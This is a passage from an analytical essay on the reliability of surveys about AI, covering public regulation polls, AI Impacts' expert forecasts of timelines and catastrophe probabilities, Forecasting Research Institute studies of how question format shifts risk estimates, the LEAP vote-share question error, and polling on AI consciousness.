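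Majority support for more regulation is about as robust. In YouGov's *AI* (2026), 48% of Americans wanted AI much more regulated and another 27% somewhat more. Annenberg asked whether government had done too much, too little or about the right amount to regulate AI, and 65% said "too little", even though this kind of question lowered the figure in YouGov's Ukraine experiment. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, voters still preferred rules when the pollster told them that the United States might lose its lead as a result.

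The size of a majority for an AI policy is much less certain than its existence. In 2023, YouGov found 58% to 61% in favour of a pause in some AI research under three wordings. When Rethink Priorities toned down the reference to the technology leaders who had called for the pause and added the view of others who opposed it, 51% were in favour and 25% against. In polls from late 2022 and early 2023, 82% supported government regulation of AI in general. Support for an agency modelled on the one that approves medicines was 55% and 70% on two almost identical questions.

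Americans' answers about whether AI is good or bad overall change with the wording of the question, and so does the share who expect it to cause extinction. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of surveys mainly from North America and Europe, also found mixed evidence on general sentiment but broad support for careful management and regulation. Many people may have no overall verdict. When Slingshot Strategies let 1,087 adults answer aloud in 2026 for *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words*, the largest group, at 33%, was "concerned but mixed". If a pollster asks such people for a single verdict, their answer will depend on which considerations the question brings to mind.

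Some changes in poll results do not come from wording. Napolitan News Service's *Survey Of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2026) repeated a question on whether programs like ChatGPT are good or bad for America. In July 2025, 48% of voters said good and 28% said bad, but by March 2026 each answer got 39%. The wording was the same and the shift is too large to be sampling error, so opinion probably became more negative, at least about chatbots.

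Robust majorities can also consist of people who care little about the subject. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) had people choose the most important issue from a series of short lists, so they couldn't call everything important. AI ranked 30th of 40, although it was rising faster than any other issue. Steady totals also don't show that individuals have made up their minds. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the share saying government had done too little was 65% in February and March and 68% in June and July, a difference within sampling error. Converse's totals hardly moved either, even though many respondents changed sides.

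## What do surveys of AI researchers measure?

If the public's answers are unreliable because people know little about AI, researchers' answers should be more reliable, since researchers know what current systems can do and most of them are used to working with probabilities. The best test is a series of surveys of AI researchers that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 survey remains the main source, because AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods still described the 2024 results as "coming soon" in October 2025, and AI Impacts had posted none on its blog by January 2026.

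Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) describe that round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They collected the names of people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, emailed everyone whose address they could find, and offered $50 for taking part. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) responded.

AI Impacts put most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, partly to keep the survey short and partly to compare wordings. The survey therefore contains several split-ballot experiments.

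### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

One group of 1,714 respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Another 774 respondents answered the same question about every occupation instead of every task, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. AI Impacts told both groups to consider feasibility, not adoption.

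Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could also do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. Other rounds of the survey also had a gap, of 75 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022, so one unusual sample doesn't explain it.

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but the questions differed in other ways too. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about a job that is hard to automate brings obstacles to mind, and on Zaller and Feldman's theory those obstacles would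 influence the next answer. AI Impacts would have to change one difference at a time to find out which matters.

Another experiment in the survey came closer to doing that. AI Impacts asked half the respondents how many years it would take for the chance of an event to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It asked the other half for the chance of the event within fixed periods, which were 10, 20 and 40 years for the question about AI doing every task. On that question, the 50% point was 17 years away (roughly 2040) when the probabilities were fixed and 34 years away (roughly 2057) when the years were fixed. Fixing the years also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. In the preprint of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) say they do not know which version is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally to get the 2047 date.

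AI Impacts also asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level ability their own area had covered since they started working in it, then extended that rate forward. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for every task and far from the 93 years for every occupation. This only weakly supports the earlier date. The method assumes a constant rate of progress, though 60% of respondents said their area had sped up. It also projects each area separately, but machines couldn't do every task until the slowest area reached human level.

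### From three answers to one date

No respondent had to name 2047 or 2116 for those dates to appear in the results. Each person gives three points, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. AI Impacts fits a curve to them from the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero and rise towards 100%. Two numbers fix the shape of a gamma curve, so it usually passes near the three points and not exactly through them. AI Impacts then averages everyone's curves. If Fᵢ(t) is the chance that respondent i gives to the event happening within t years, the combined forecast is

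F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

and the published date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%.

Suppose three respondents' curves reach 50% after 10, 20 and 200 years, and each has the simplest gamma shape, in which the chance that the event has still not happened halves every 10, 20 or 200 years. The averaged curve reaches 50% after about 25 years, compared with 20 years for the middle respondent and 77 years for the plain average of the three dates. If the most sceptical respondent changes "200 years" to "never", which AI Impacts recorded in 2023 as 100 million years, the averaged curve reaches 50% after 29 years. Averaging the curves limits the effect of a few extreme answers, but the result is not the date a typical researcher gave.

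A change of opinion moves the forecast date further when the probability rises slowly over time. The combined forecast for occupations rises from 10% in 2037 to 50% in 2116, or about half a percentage point a year. If the average probability fell by five points, the 50% date would be a decade or more later. The forecast for tasks rises about two points a year between 10% and 50%, so the same fall would delay its 50% date by only two or three years. Between 2022 and 2023, the 50% date for occupations moved from 2164 to 2116, a 48-year shift that may reflect a fairly modest change in the probabilities people gave.

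The date for occupations is also far later than the years many respondents were asked about. Those given fixed years were normally asked about periods of up to 50 years, which in 2023 meant up to 2073. If someone still put the chance below 50% for 2073, the year their curve reaches 50% comes from the shape of the gamma distribution, not from any answer they gave.

In December, AI Impacts (2024) published Tom Adamczewski's report *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, which revised the analysis of the 2023 answers. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (Weinstein-Raun, 2024) announced the report, along with open-source code that lets anyone redo the calculation in their own way. Reanalysis can show how much a forecast date depends on the statistician's choices, but it can't settle whether 17 or 34 years is closer to what researchers believe, because that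 difference was already in the answers.

### A narrower event with a higher probability

Nearly every respondent answered two questions about outcomes as bad as extinction. For one, they had to assume that machines able to do every task will exist some day, and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". For the other, they gave a single probability in response to one of three versions of the question, which AI Impacts assigned at random. In the table below, "catastrophe" means human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity.

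| Event | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause a catastrophe | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Humans fail to control advanced AI, and this causes a catastrophe | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause a catastrophe within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Extremely bad outcome, as one of five | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

AI could cause a catastrophe without anyone losing control of it, for example if someone used it to design a virus. A catastrophe through loss of control therefore can't be more likely than a catastrophe from AI by any route, but respondents gave it a higher median and mean probability. With groups of this size, chance alone would produce a gap in means as large as 3.2 points in fewer than one in a hundred surveys. The 2022 round had a gap in the same direction, with means of 20.5% for loss of control and 15.7%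 for any route.

Nobody saw both versions, so no individual contradicted themselves. But random groups of this size should hold nearly the same views, so the answers to at least one version were not what its respondents would have said after thinking of every route to catastrophe. Psychologists know this pattern well. In a 1983 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people thought a deadly flood in North America was less likely than a deadly flood caused by a Californian earthquake. People find an outcome easier to believe when a named cause gives them a story of how it could happen.

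The 100-year limit left the median at 5% and lowered the mean by 1.8 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Respondents may expect most of the danger to come within 100 years, which would be reasonable if machines can do every task by the middle of the century. They may also have paid little attention to the time limit. The medians are consistent with either explanation.

The last row of the table looks odd for another reason. The mean probability for "extremely bad" outcomes was 9%, against 16% for a catastrophe from AI advances. It should have been the higher of the two, because "extremely bad" outcomes seem to include catastrophes and perhaps other disasters, and respondents were told to assume that the powerful machines would exist. Perhaps some respondents would not call a permanent loss of human power extremely bad if the machines ruled well, but the format of the question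 seems a more likely cause. Anyone dividing 100% among five outcomes has to leave some probability for the other four, while someone giving a single number can write 20% without considering what else might happen.

AI Impacts reports that the median researcher gives at least a 5% chance to extinction or a similar outcome, and describes this finding as robust across question versions. It is robust in the sense that no version brought the median below 5%, but agreement between versions is reassuring only when they describe the same event. The events in the table differ in cause, time limit and severity, so valid answers should also differ, in a coherent order. The answers instead resemble what people might give if they had a general sense that disaster is unlikely but possible, and turned that sense into a round number.

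### Medians that stay put

Because AI Impacts has kept most of its questions almost identical, the rounds can show how answers change over time.

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance that machines can do every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance that machines can do every occupation | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
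| Median chance of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median chance of explosive technological progress within two years of machines doing every task | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Share who want society to prioritise AI safety research more | 49% | 68% | 70% |

The median probability that respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, but the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The median stayed the same because so many people give similar round numbers. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least 5% and 38% gave at least 10%, so about a fifth of all answers lay between 5% and just under 10%, most of them presumably at exactly 5%. The median stays within a cluster of that size as long as the share giving 10% or more is between 30% and 50%.

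We would also expect answers to cluster at 5% if people used the number to mean "small, but not nothing". It is hard to know how literally to take such answers, since members of the public gave estimates as low as one in 15 million when researchers showed them the odds of other rare events.

The 13-year move in the date for every task probably does reflect a change in researchers' opinions. It happened between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. Even the later of the two 2023 versions gave 34 years, compared with 37 in the combined 2022 forecast. AI Impacts surveyed researchers from four more publication venues in 2023, but respondents from the original two held very similar opinions to the full sample.

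Researchers' views on particular tasks changed much less. For the 32 tasks in both rounds, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, the expected date moved earlier by one year on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. Compared with 2016, the dates for 15 of 18 tasks had moved later, even though the expected date for AI to be able to do every task had moved 14 years earlier. Researchers do not seem to base their estimate for all tasks on their estimates for familiar, concrete ones. The overall estimate may reflect a general feeling about the speed of the field, which ChatGPT could have changed within months.

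Each round is a new cross-section, so a steady median, like Converse's steady totals, could hide a great deal of switching by individuals.

### Who answered

If 85% of the people invited did not respond, the opinions of the other 15% may be unusual. The size of the resulting error in an average or a percentage is

bias = (1 − response rate) × (figure for respondents − figure for non-respondents)

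A gap of just over nine percentage points between respondents and non-respondents could make the 5% median wrong. Among respondents, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. If the figure among non-respondents were below 49%, fewer than half of all those invited would have given 5% or more, and the median for the whole group would drop below 5%.

A common concern is that worried people are more likely to take part. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by describing the subject only as the future of AI progress. Its figures suggest that the questions themselves put off few people. Of the roughly 15,700 people who were reached but gave no answers, only 492 had opened the survey, so the other 97% never saw a question. Of those who answered anything, 95% reached the end, so few people left when extinction came up.

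Some invited researchers may have recognised AI Impacts or followed a link to its earlier surveys, and guessed what the new one would ask. In 2022 the group sent invitations under different logos and affiliations and saw no systematic difference in response, though Katja Grace, who leads the survey, says this was not a careful experiment. In 2024 the group gave people who declined the survey a link where they could explain why. Only 12 did, and two of them cited the consequences they expected from such research, including campaigns to slow AI down. Twelve explanations are far too few to estimate how many sceptics decline.

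The known differences in response rates between groups do not all bias the results in the same direction. Women were about two thirds as likely to respond as the average researcher and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of those invited. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia were also less likely to respond, and those who did gave higher probabilities of catastrophe, so correcting for their lower response rate would raise the estimate.

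AI Impacts' best reply is that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" (for example, "I can't remember thinking about this") about the social impacts of machines smarter than humans also gave a median of 5% for a catastrophe. They are unlikely to have taken the survey because AI risk worried them. Only 10% of all respondents called the subject a particular interest. This is good evidence that the 5% figure isn't due to committed worriers, although it can't rule out that committed sceptics declined to take the survey.

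The same result also suggests that the 5% may reflect little expertise on the subject, since people who can't remember thinking about it gave the same median as everybody else. Converse would have suspected non-attitudes, but these researchers may have made a quick and sincere judgement from what they know about AI. Either way, people who have published on machine learning have not necessarily studied its dangers.

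Other surveys of researchers produced different results. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of authors from two of the same conferences, with a response rate of about 20%, in which the median probability of "extremely bad" outcomes was 2%. In a 2022 survey of researchers who work on language, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Only about 5% of the target population took part. The question was about plausibility rather than probability, so someone who gives catastrophe a 5% chance might agree or disagree.

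### Concern that nobody prompts

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, has objected to the questions more than to the sample. He thinks many of them reflect the perspective of people already worried about existential risk. Some also require respondents to assume that machines able to do every task will be built, which not every researcher accepts.

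The point about the assumption is correct for the question with five outcomes, but the three questions on catastrophe don't contain it, and their medians were no lower. AI Impacts adds that half the respondents rated everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction. These replies don't answer Dietterich's broader complaint. Almost every respondent had to put a number on extinction, including those who would never have raised it themselves, and randomly assigning respondents to different versions can't show what they would have talked about instead.

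Cian O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) surveyed more than 4,000 researchers, using open questions that let them describe their hopes and fears about AI in their own words. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, a member of the UCL team, answers "Our survey suggests not".

The two surveys can both be right, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still name misinformation when asked what worries them, since it is already happening. The AI Impacts results fit this reading. When respondents rated eleven scenarios, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. AI Impacts also ranked the scenarios by the share of respondents expressing extreme concern, and a catastrophe from a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh. Grace writes that AI researchers commonly seem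 to express more concern about problems other than extinction. Open questions measure what people think of first, not how likely they think something is once someone has raised it. In the British poll, for example, fewer people named AI as a cause of extinction when they weren't given a list.

Grace criticizes the UCL survey for its 4% response rate, for reporting no effort that she could find to measure non-response bias, and for apparently excluding 20% of completed questionnaires. She has a stake in the comparison. The difference in response rates also matters less than it seems to. By the formula above, a 10-point gap between respondents and non-respondents would cause an error of 8.5 points at a 15% response rate and 9.6 points at 4%. AI Impacts makes a stronger case with its evidence that the gap is small.

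Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts examined why experts disagree about AI risk. Of those surveyed, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas of this kind.

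Field takes this to mean that explaining the concepts clearly is a good place to start. People who learn the arguments may become more worried, but people who are already worried are also more likely to seek the arguments out. A single survey can't separate these two explanations, and 111 people is a small sample. The 78% also comes from an agree-disagree question, so acquiescence may have inflated it. The AI Impacts data show a similar but weaker pattern. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave somewhat higher probabilities of very bad outcomes than those who had not, but the median among people who had thought little was still 5%.

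A researcher can think that AI could end in disaster without thinking that the public is right to worry. In the 2023 survey, 55% said that people's concerns about future risks were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research, while 58% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Many respondents must hold both views. Optimists and pessimists are also closer in their views than those labels imply. About two thirds of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

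This mixture makes researchers' policy preferences hard to infer from their forecasts. When AI Impacts asked researchers in 2023 what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower than the current speed, 27% the current speed and 38% faster. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favour slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. Opinion may well have shifted in three years of rapid progress, but the two surveys also asked different questions. The 2023 question was about optimism rather than policy, and about AI progress in general rather than only frontier AI. Putting it to a new sample from the same conferences would show how much of the difference comes from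 changed opinions.

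## Can people put a number on an unlikely catastrophe?

Many AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5%. The best test of whether people mean such figures literally comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. It asked members of the public, in two formats, how likely human extinction is, and the median answers differed by a factor of 750,000.

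### Five percent or one in 15 million

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 tournament in which specialists debated threats to humanity with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. In the survey that accompanied the tournament, the institute asked 912 college graduates for the percentage chance that humanity would go extinct by 2100 and the chance that AI would be the cause.

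In a follow-up survey of the same sample, the institute first showed people ten known probabilities, ranging from a coin landing tails (1 in 2) through death by lightning (1 in 300,000) to a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

| Group and format | Median for extinction by 2100 | Median for extinction caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
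| Public, percentage | 5% | 2% |
| Public, "1 in X" after examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |
| Experts, percentage | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters, percentage | 1% | 0.38% |

The second format came later, so this was not a split-ballot experiment, but it is hard to think of any news that could have reduced people's estimates so much. The gap matters for policy because, with eight billion people, a 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 15 million chance amounts to about 530.

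### Three possible causes

Rounding explains some of the gap. Most people give percentages as whole numbers, so their smallest answer above zero is 1%. Someone who thinks the chance is 1 in 10,000 would have to write 0.01%, which few people do. For risks below 1%, *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests that frequencies may be more useful than percentages because they avoid decimals. But rounding alone would turn 1 in 15 million into 0%, or into 1% for people who did not want to say "impossible". The median was 5%, so at least half the sample answered 5% or more.

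Many people may use 5% to mean "small". We mostly see percentages used for fairly likely events, such as rain or an election win, and "1 in" odds used for lotteries and freak accidents. A person who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely could therefore answer 5% when asked for a percentage and one in several million when asked for odds, without changing their opinion.

The third possible explanation is anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to numbers they have just seen. The median of 1 in 15 million is slightly less likely than the rarest example respondents saw, 1 in 10 million. Respondents may have used the examples as a scale and placed extinction near the rare end. But a percentage scale can also influence answers, because it makes chances below 1% hard to indicate.

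The "1 in X" format can also confuse people. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* warns that readers may think 1 in 700 is a bigger risk than 1 in 500, because 700 is the bigger number. A worried respondent could make the same mistake and write a very large X.

The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so its results can't separate their effects. An experiment with four groups could do so. Two groups would answer in percentages and two in "1 in X". One group in each pair would see the examples first, with lightning shown as 0.0003% to the group using percentages. It would also help to show some respondents more familiar risks, such as the roughly 1 in 100 lifetime chance of dying in a car accident. If they still gave an X in the millions, anchoring would be a poor explanation.

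### Why neither figure is the true belief

Each format has advantages. "1 in X" leaves room for very small numbers, and the examples remind people how rare some events are. But *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009) cites a study in which 29 of 36 students were better calibrated when they gave probabilities than when they gave odds. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, their 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time. The students were predicting events like the pound falling below a dollar within two months, so the result is weak evidence about forecasts of extinction. Betting odds are also not quite the same as "1 in X".

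Respondents who gave either median answer would probably have revised it if they had considered how long it implies humanity will last. If the risk stayed at 1 in 15 million for every period as long as the one from 2022 to 2100, humanity could expect to last more than a billion years, which is longer than animals have existed. At 5% per period, it could expect to last about 1,500 years. The risk need not stay constant, but these figures show roughly what each answer would mean if it did.

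Combining the two medians doesn't help. Their ordinary average is 2.5%, their geometric mean is about 1 in 17,000, and the survey gives no reason to prefer either.

Perhaps most respondents had no number in mind before the institute asked for one, but they may still have had an opinion about which risks are larger. The median for extinction caused by AI was 40% of the median for extinction from any cause when people answered in percentages, and 50% when they answered in the "1 in X" format. The two formats gave roughly similar results for how AI compares with other dangers, but enormously different estimates of how likely those dangers are, including AI.

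### Are experts immune?

One of the institute's staff, writing in a personal capacity, has argued that the format probably affected tournament participants less than the public. Most of the experts came to the tournament with considered views, and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities.

The table supports this for superforecasters, at least on rounding, since their median of 0.38% shows that many of them were willing to go below 1%. It offers less support for the experts, whose medians of 6% and 3% are each one point above the public's. The institute gave the "1 in X" version only to the public, so it did not directly test superforecasters or experts.

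The closest evidence comes from psychiatry. In *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, Slovic and Monahan (1994) asked 191 people, mostly students, to read 32 descriptions of fictional mental patients and judge how likely each patient was to harm someone within three years. Half used a scale from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. The other half used a scale that added options for 5%, 2%, 1%, 1 in 1,000 and less than 1 in 1,000, and had "greater than 40%" as its highest option. The mean answer was 44% on the first scale and 12% on the second.

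They then repeated the test, with eight of the descriptions, on 137 clinicians who worked with the courts and had an average of 12 years in practice. The clinicians' mean estimate fell from 41% on one scale to 19% on the other. Yet they ranked the patients in almost the same order on both scales, with a correlation of 0.99, and called about a third of them dangerous either way. Slovic and Monahan concluded that people had treated the scale as a row of positions. Among the students, a typical respondent began calling patients dangerous at 60% on one scale and 20% on the other, but both points were about three fifths of the way along.

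The second scale also put all probabilities above 40% into a single option, which must have lowered some answers, so the small options may not explain the whole difference. Using fictional patients could also have put the clinicians at a disadvantage. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) addressed that objection by having 409 members of an American association of forensic psychiatrists judge summaries of real cases. The effect remained, even when the clinicians received instruction in making such judgements or estimated how many patients out of a group would be violent.

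Switching to frequencies lowered the clinicians' estimates, but at any given likelihood, clinicians who had expressed it as a frequency considered the patient more of a risk. Slovic and colleagues suggest that frequencies bring more frightening images to mind. So a person who answers "1 in 1,000" may be more alarmed than one who answers "1%", and ranking respondents by their numbers would then place the less alarmed person higher.

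These studies make it unlikely that expertise alone protects AI researchers from this effect. They don't show how large the effect would be, because the clinicians' answers changed by a factor of about two on scales too narrow to show a factor of 750,000. Superforecasters may well do better than clinicians, because they earned their reputation on questions whose answers later became known. Wright and colleagues think experts become good at probabilities through this kind of feedback, and they give American weather forecasters as the leading example. They reviewed nine studies comparing experts' and lay people's judgements of risk and found little evidence that the experts were more accurate.

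Even superforecasters get almost no feedback on very small probabilities. If a thousand unrelated events each have a 0.1% chance of happening, there is a 37% chance that none of them happens (0.999 multiplied by itself a thousand times). A forecaster who gave each event a 0.1% chance and saw none happen would therefore learn little about whether the right figure was 0.1% or one in a million. Avital Morris and the institute say that people also tend to ignore very unlikely events until somebody asks about them, and then give them too much weight. After the tournament, they planned to test whether top forecasters could judge tiny probabilities without contradicting themselves, and whether it helped to ask if a risk was higher or lower than a known one, such as being struck by lightning.

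Morris and the institute also describe an argument that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, we should be cautious and treat the smaller figure as if it were the larger. That would be reasonable if errors ran equally in both directions. But if people who believe in a one-in-a-million chance often write 1%, as the public survey suggests they might, the rule would exaggerate the risk a second time.

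### How repeatable are probability judgements?

Researchers can also judge a format by its reliability. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, compared two formats in a series of surveys of 1,147 people recruited online. Respondents forecast quantities such as the dollar's exchange rate with the Russian rouble on a future date. In the probability format, they divided 100% among ranges, such as 80 to 85 roubles. In the quantile format, the researchers fixed the probabilities and respondents supplied the values. For example, respondents named a rate that they thought had a 5% chance of being at or above the true one, then did the same for 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%.

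Zhu and colleagues scored everyone's accuracy in the first and fifth surveys. Scores from the two surveys correlated at 0.26 in the probability format and 0.58 in the quantile format. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a test would need about four times as many probability questions to be as repeatable as the quantile version. The probability format was also less consistent within a single survey. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently the same people do well across a set of questions, ranged from 0.06 to 0.56 for probabilities and from 0.54 to 0.76 for quantiles.

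These figures describe how consistently a format identifies good forecasters, not how often someone repeats the same probability. Some of the difference may also come from the scoring. In simulations, the probability scores bunched together when events turned out as expected, which makes it hard to tell forecasters apart. Some people also made errors in the quantile format, giving values that went down when they should have gone up.

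Still, the result is a reason to be careful with the most common kind of question about AI risk, which asks for the probability of a fixed event. A survey could instead fix the probability, as AI Impacts did for half its respondents, and ask for a quantity, such as the year by which the chance of extinction will reach 1%. The answers might be more repeatable without being more accurate.

### A share of votes reported as a chance

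In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects monthly forecasts from more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results. For one question, panelists read descriptions of "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" AI progress by the end of 2030, and forecast what percentage of panelists would then choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. On average, experts answered 23% for "rapid" and 28% for "slow". The institute first reported the 23% as the chance experts gave to rapid progress.

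A candidate's expected share of the vote is different from her chance of winning, so a pollster who expects her to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that she will win. Suppose a panelist is 51% sure that progress will be so fast that everyone chooses "rapid", and otherwise expects nobody to choose it. The expected share is 0.51 × 100% + 0.49 × 0%, or 51%. The median share is 100%, because that outcome is more than 50% likely. If the panelist were only 49% sure, the expected share would fall to 49% and the median share to zero.

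Which of these the panelist should report depends on how the institute scores the answer, a. The expected penalty is

- under squared error: 0.51 × (100 − a)² + 0.49 × a², which is lowest when a is 51
- under absolute error: 0.51 × (100 − a) + 0.49 × a = 51 − 0.02a, which is lowest when a is 100

The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, reports that the institute uses squared error. The best answer in this example is therefore 51%, the same as the panelist's probability, but only because the panel is certain to be unanimous and right. Without that certainty, the best answer can differ from the panelist's probability. Someone who thinks rapid progress is 23% likely might expect 86% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The best answer is then 35%. If experts with the same view of the panel answered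 23%, they would think rapid progress only about 5% likely.

Probably few panelists did this calculation. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly scenarios, and did not repeat at the end what panelists had to estimate. One superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread it. titotal points out that the report's authors had confused the question with two others: the chance of rapid progress and the chance that "rapid" would be the panel's most common choice.

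The authors asked about votes because people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. Nobody could then score a direct forecast, but anyone can count the panel's votes. Ezra Karger, a co-author, also argued that a whole panel's judgement is worth more than one member's, since one member might stubbornly choose "rapid" whatever happened. He objected that the error had little effect on the report's five main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence.

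titotal accepts that last point, since this was one question out of 18, and sees the value of forecasts that can be scored. But a single number cannot separate what an expert believes about AI from what the expert believes about the panel. titotal's remedy is to ask for the chance of each scenario directly, then add a question about the panel for scoring.

The Forecasting Research Institute corrected *Introducing LEAP*, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". This describes the question accurately, but it can't fix the answers of people who misread it. If most panelists gave their own probability of rapid progress, the original report was closer to what they meant than the correction is. The result is therefore weak evidence both of how likely experts think rapid progress is and of what share of panelists they expect to choose "rapid". The institute's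 *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) describes a different approach, asking panelists for timelines for a "rapid AI progress" scenario.

### Is "slow" slow enough?

Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem with the vote shares, also argues in a comment on titotal's post that even the "slow" scenario assumes a great deal of progress. In that scenario, by the end of 2030 AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Bouchard puts the chance of this at well under 1 in 1,000. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, who tend to expect fast progress, gave a median date of mid-2032 for a reliable household robot, though the site's definition was more demanding in some ways.

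Panelists had no option below "slow", so someone who expected almost no progress had to predict votes for the same scenario as someone who expected a good deal of it. The labels could also have influenced them. If people treat a scale as a row of positions, as Slovic and Monahan's respondents did, they may favour a scenario just because it is in the middle.

One of the report's authors replied that panelists had to choose only the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and that the scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely people used it. Some panelists had thought the slow scenario had already arrived. On software, those panelists have been closer to right than Bouchard, since by late 2026 AI agents often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. That evidence doesn't apply to the household robots.

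Bouchard's point about the format doesn't depend on who was right about the software. If some panelists thought the slow scenario was already here and others thought it nearly impossible by 2030, they disagreed about the present as well as the future, and a prediction of 28% for "slow" could come from either group. The institute had tested a version with a section on current capabilities, but longer surveys tire respondents, who then give worse answers. The institute could measure how much the choice of scenarios matters by giving a random half of the panel a fourth option, "little or no progress since 2025", and seeing how many votes the other three lose.

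## What do surveys on AI consciousness and moral status measure?

In 2030, forecasters will be able to check whether household robots load dishwashers, but they will have no agreed way to check whether the robots feel anything. *AI and Consciousness: Shifting Focus Towards Tractable Questions* (2026) argues that science can't currently answer the second question, since researchers still dispute some human cases, such as patients with disorders of consciousness.

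Researchers can therefore test these opinions for reliability and validity but not for accuracy, and they can't learn from the answers whether an AI system is conscious. *AI models as consciousness attributors* distinguishes whether a system is conscious from whether people think it is, and points out that the features that sway people may not be the ones that would make a system conscious.

### Conscious, sentient or worth protecting

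Philosophers use "phenomenal consciousness" for felt experience and "access consciousness" for a functional property, roughly the availability of information for reasoning and report. A system might have access consciousness without feeling anything. *The state of AI consciousness research* describes a study in which researchers treated what they found in an AI model as access consciousness and took no position on whether the model feels anything. Someone who had read about that study could reasonably tell a pollster that AI is conscious, and someone who believes chatbots feel lonely could give the same answer.

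"Sentience" is often used more narrowly, to mean the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Whether an AI system has moral status is a further question. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked AI researchers and the public to imagine an AI system that they were confident had subjective experience. Both groups were largely divided on whether its welfare deserved protection for its own sake. Polls on whether AI can be conscious therefore don't measure whether people think AI matters morally.

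Dreksler and colleagues gave all respondents the same definition, "the ability to experience the world from a single point of view", with seeing, hearing, pleasure and pain as examples. They warn that stressing pleasure and pain may make people more sceptical.

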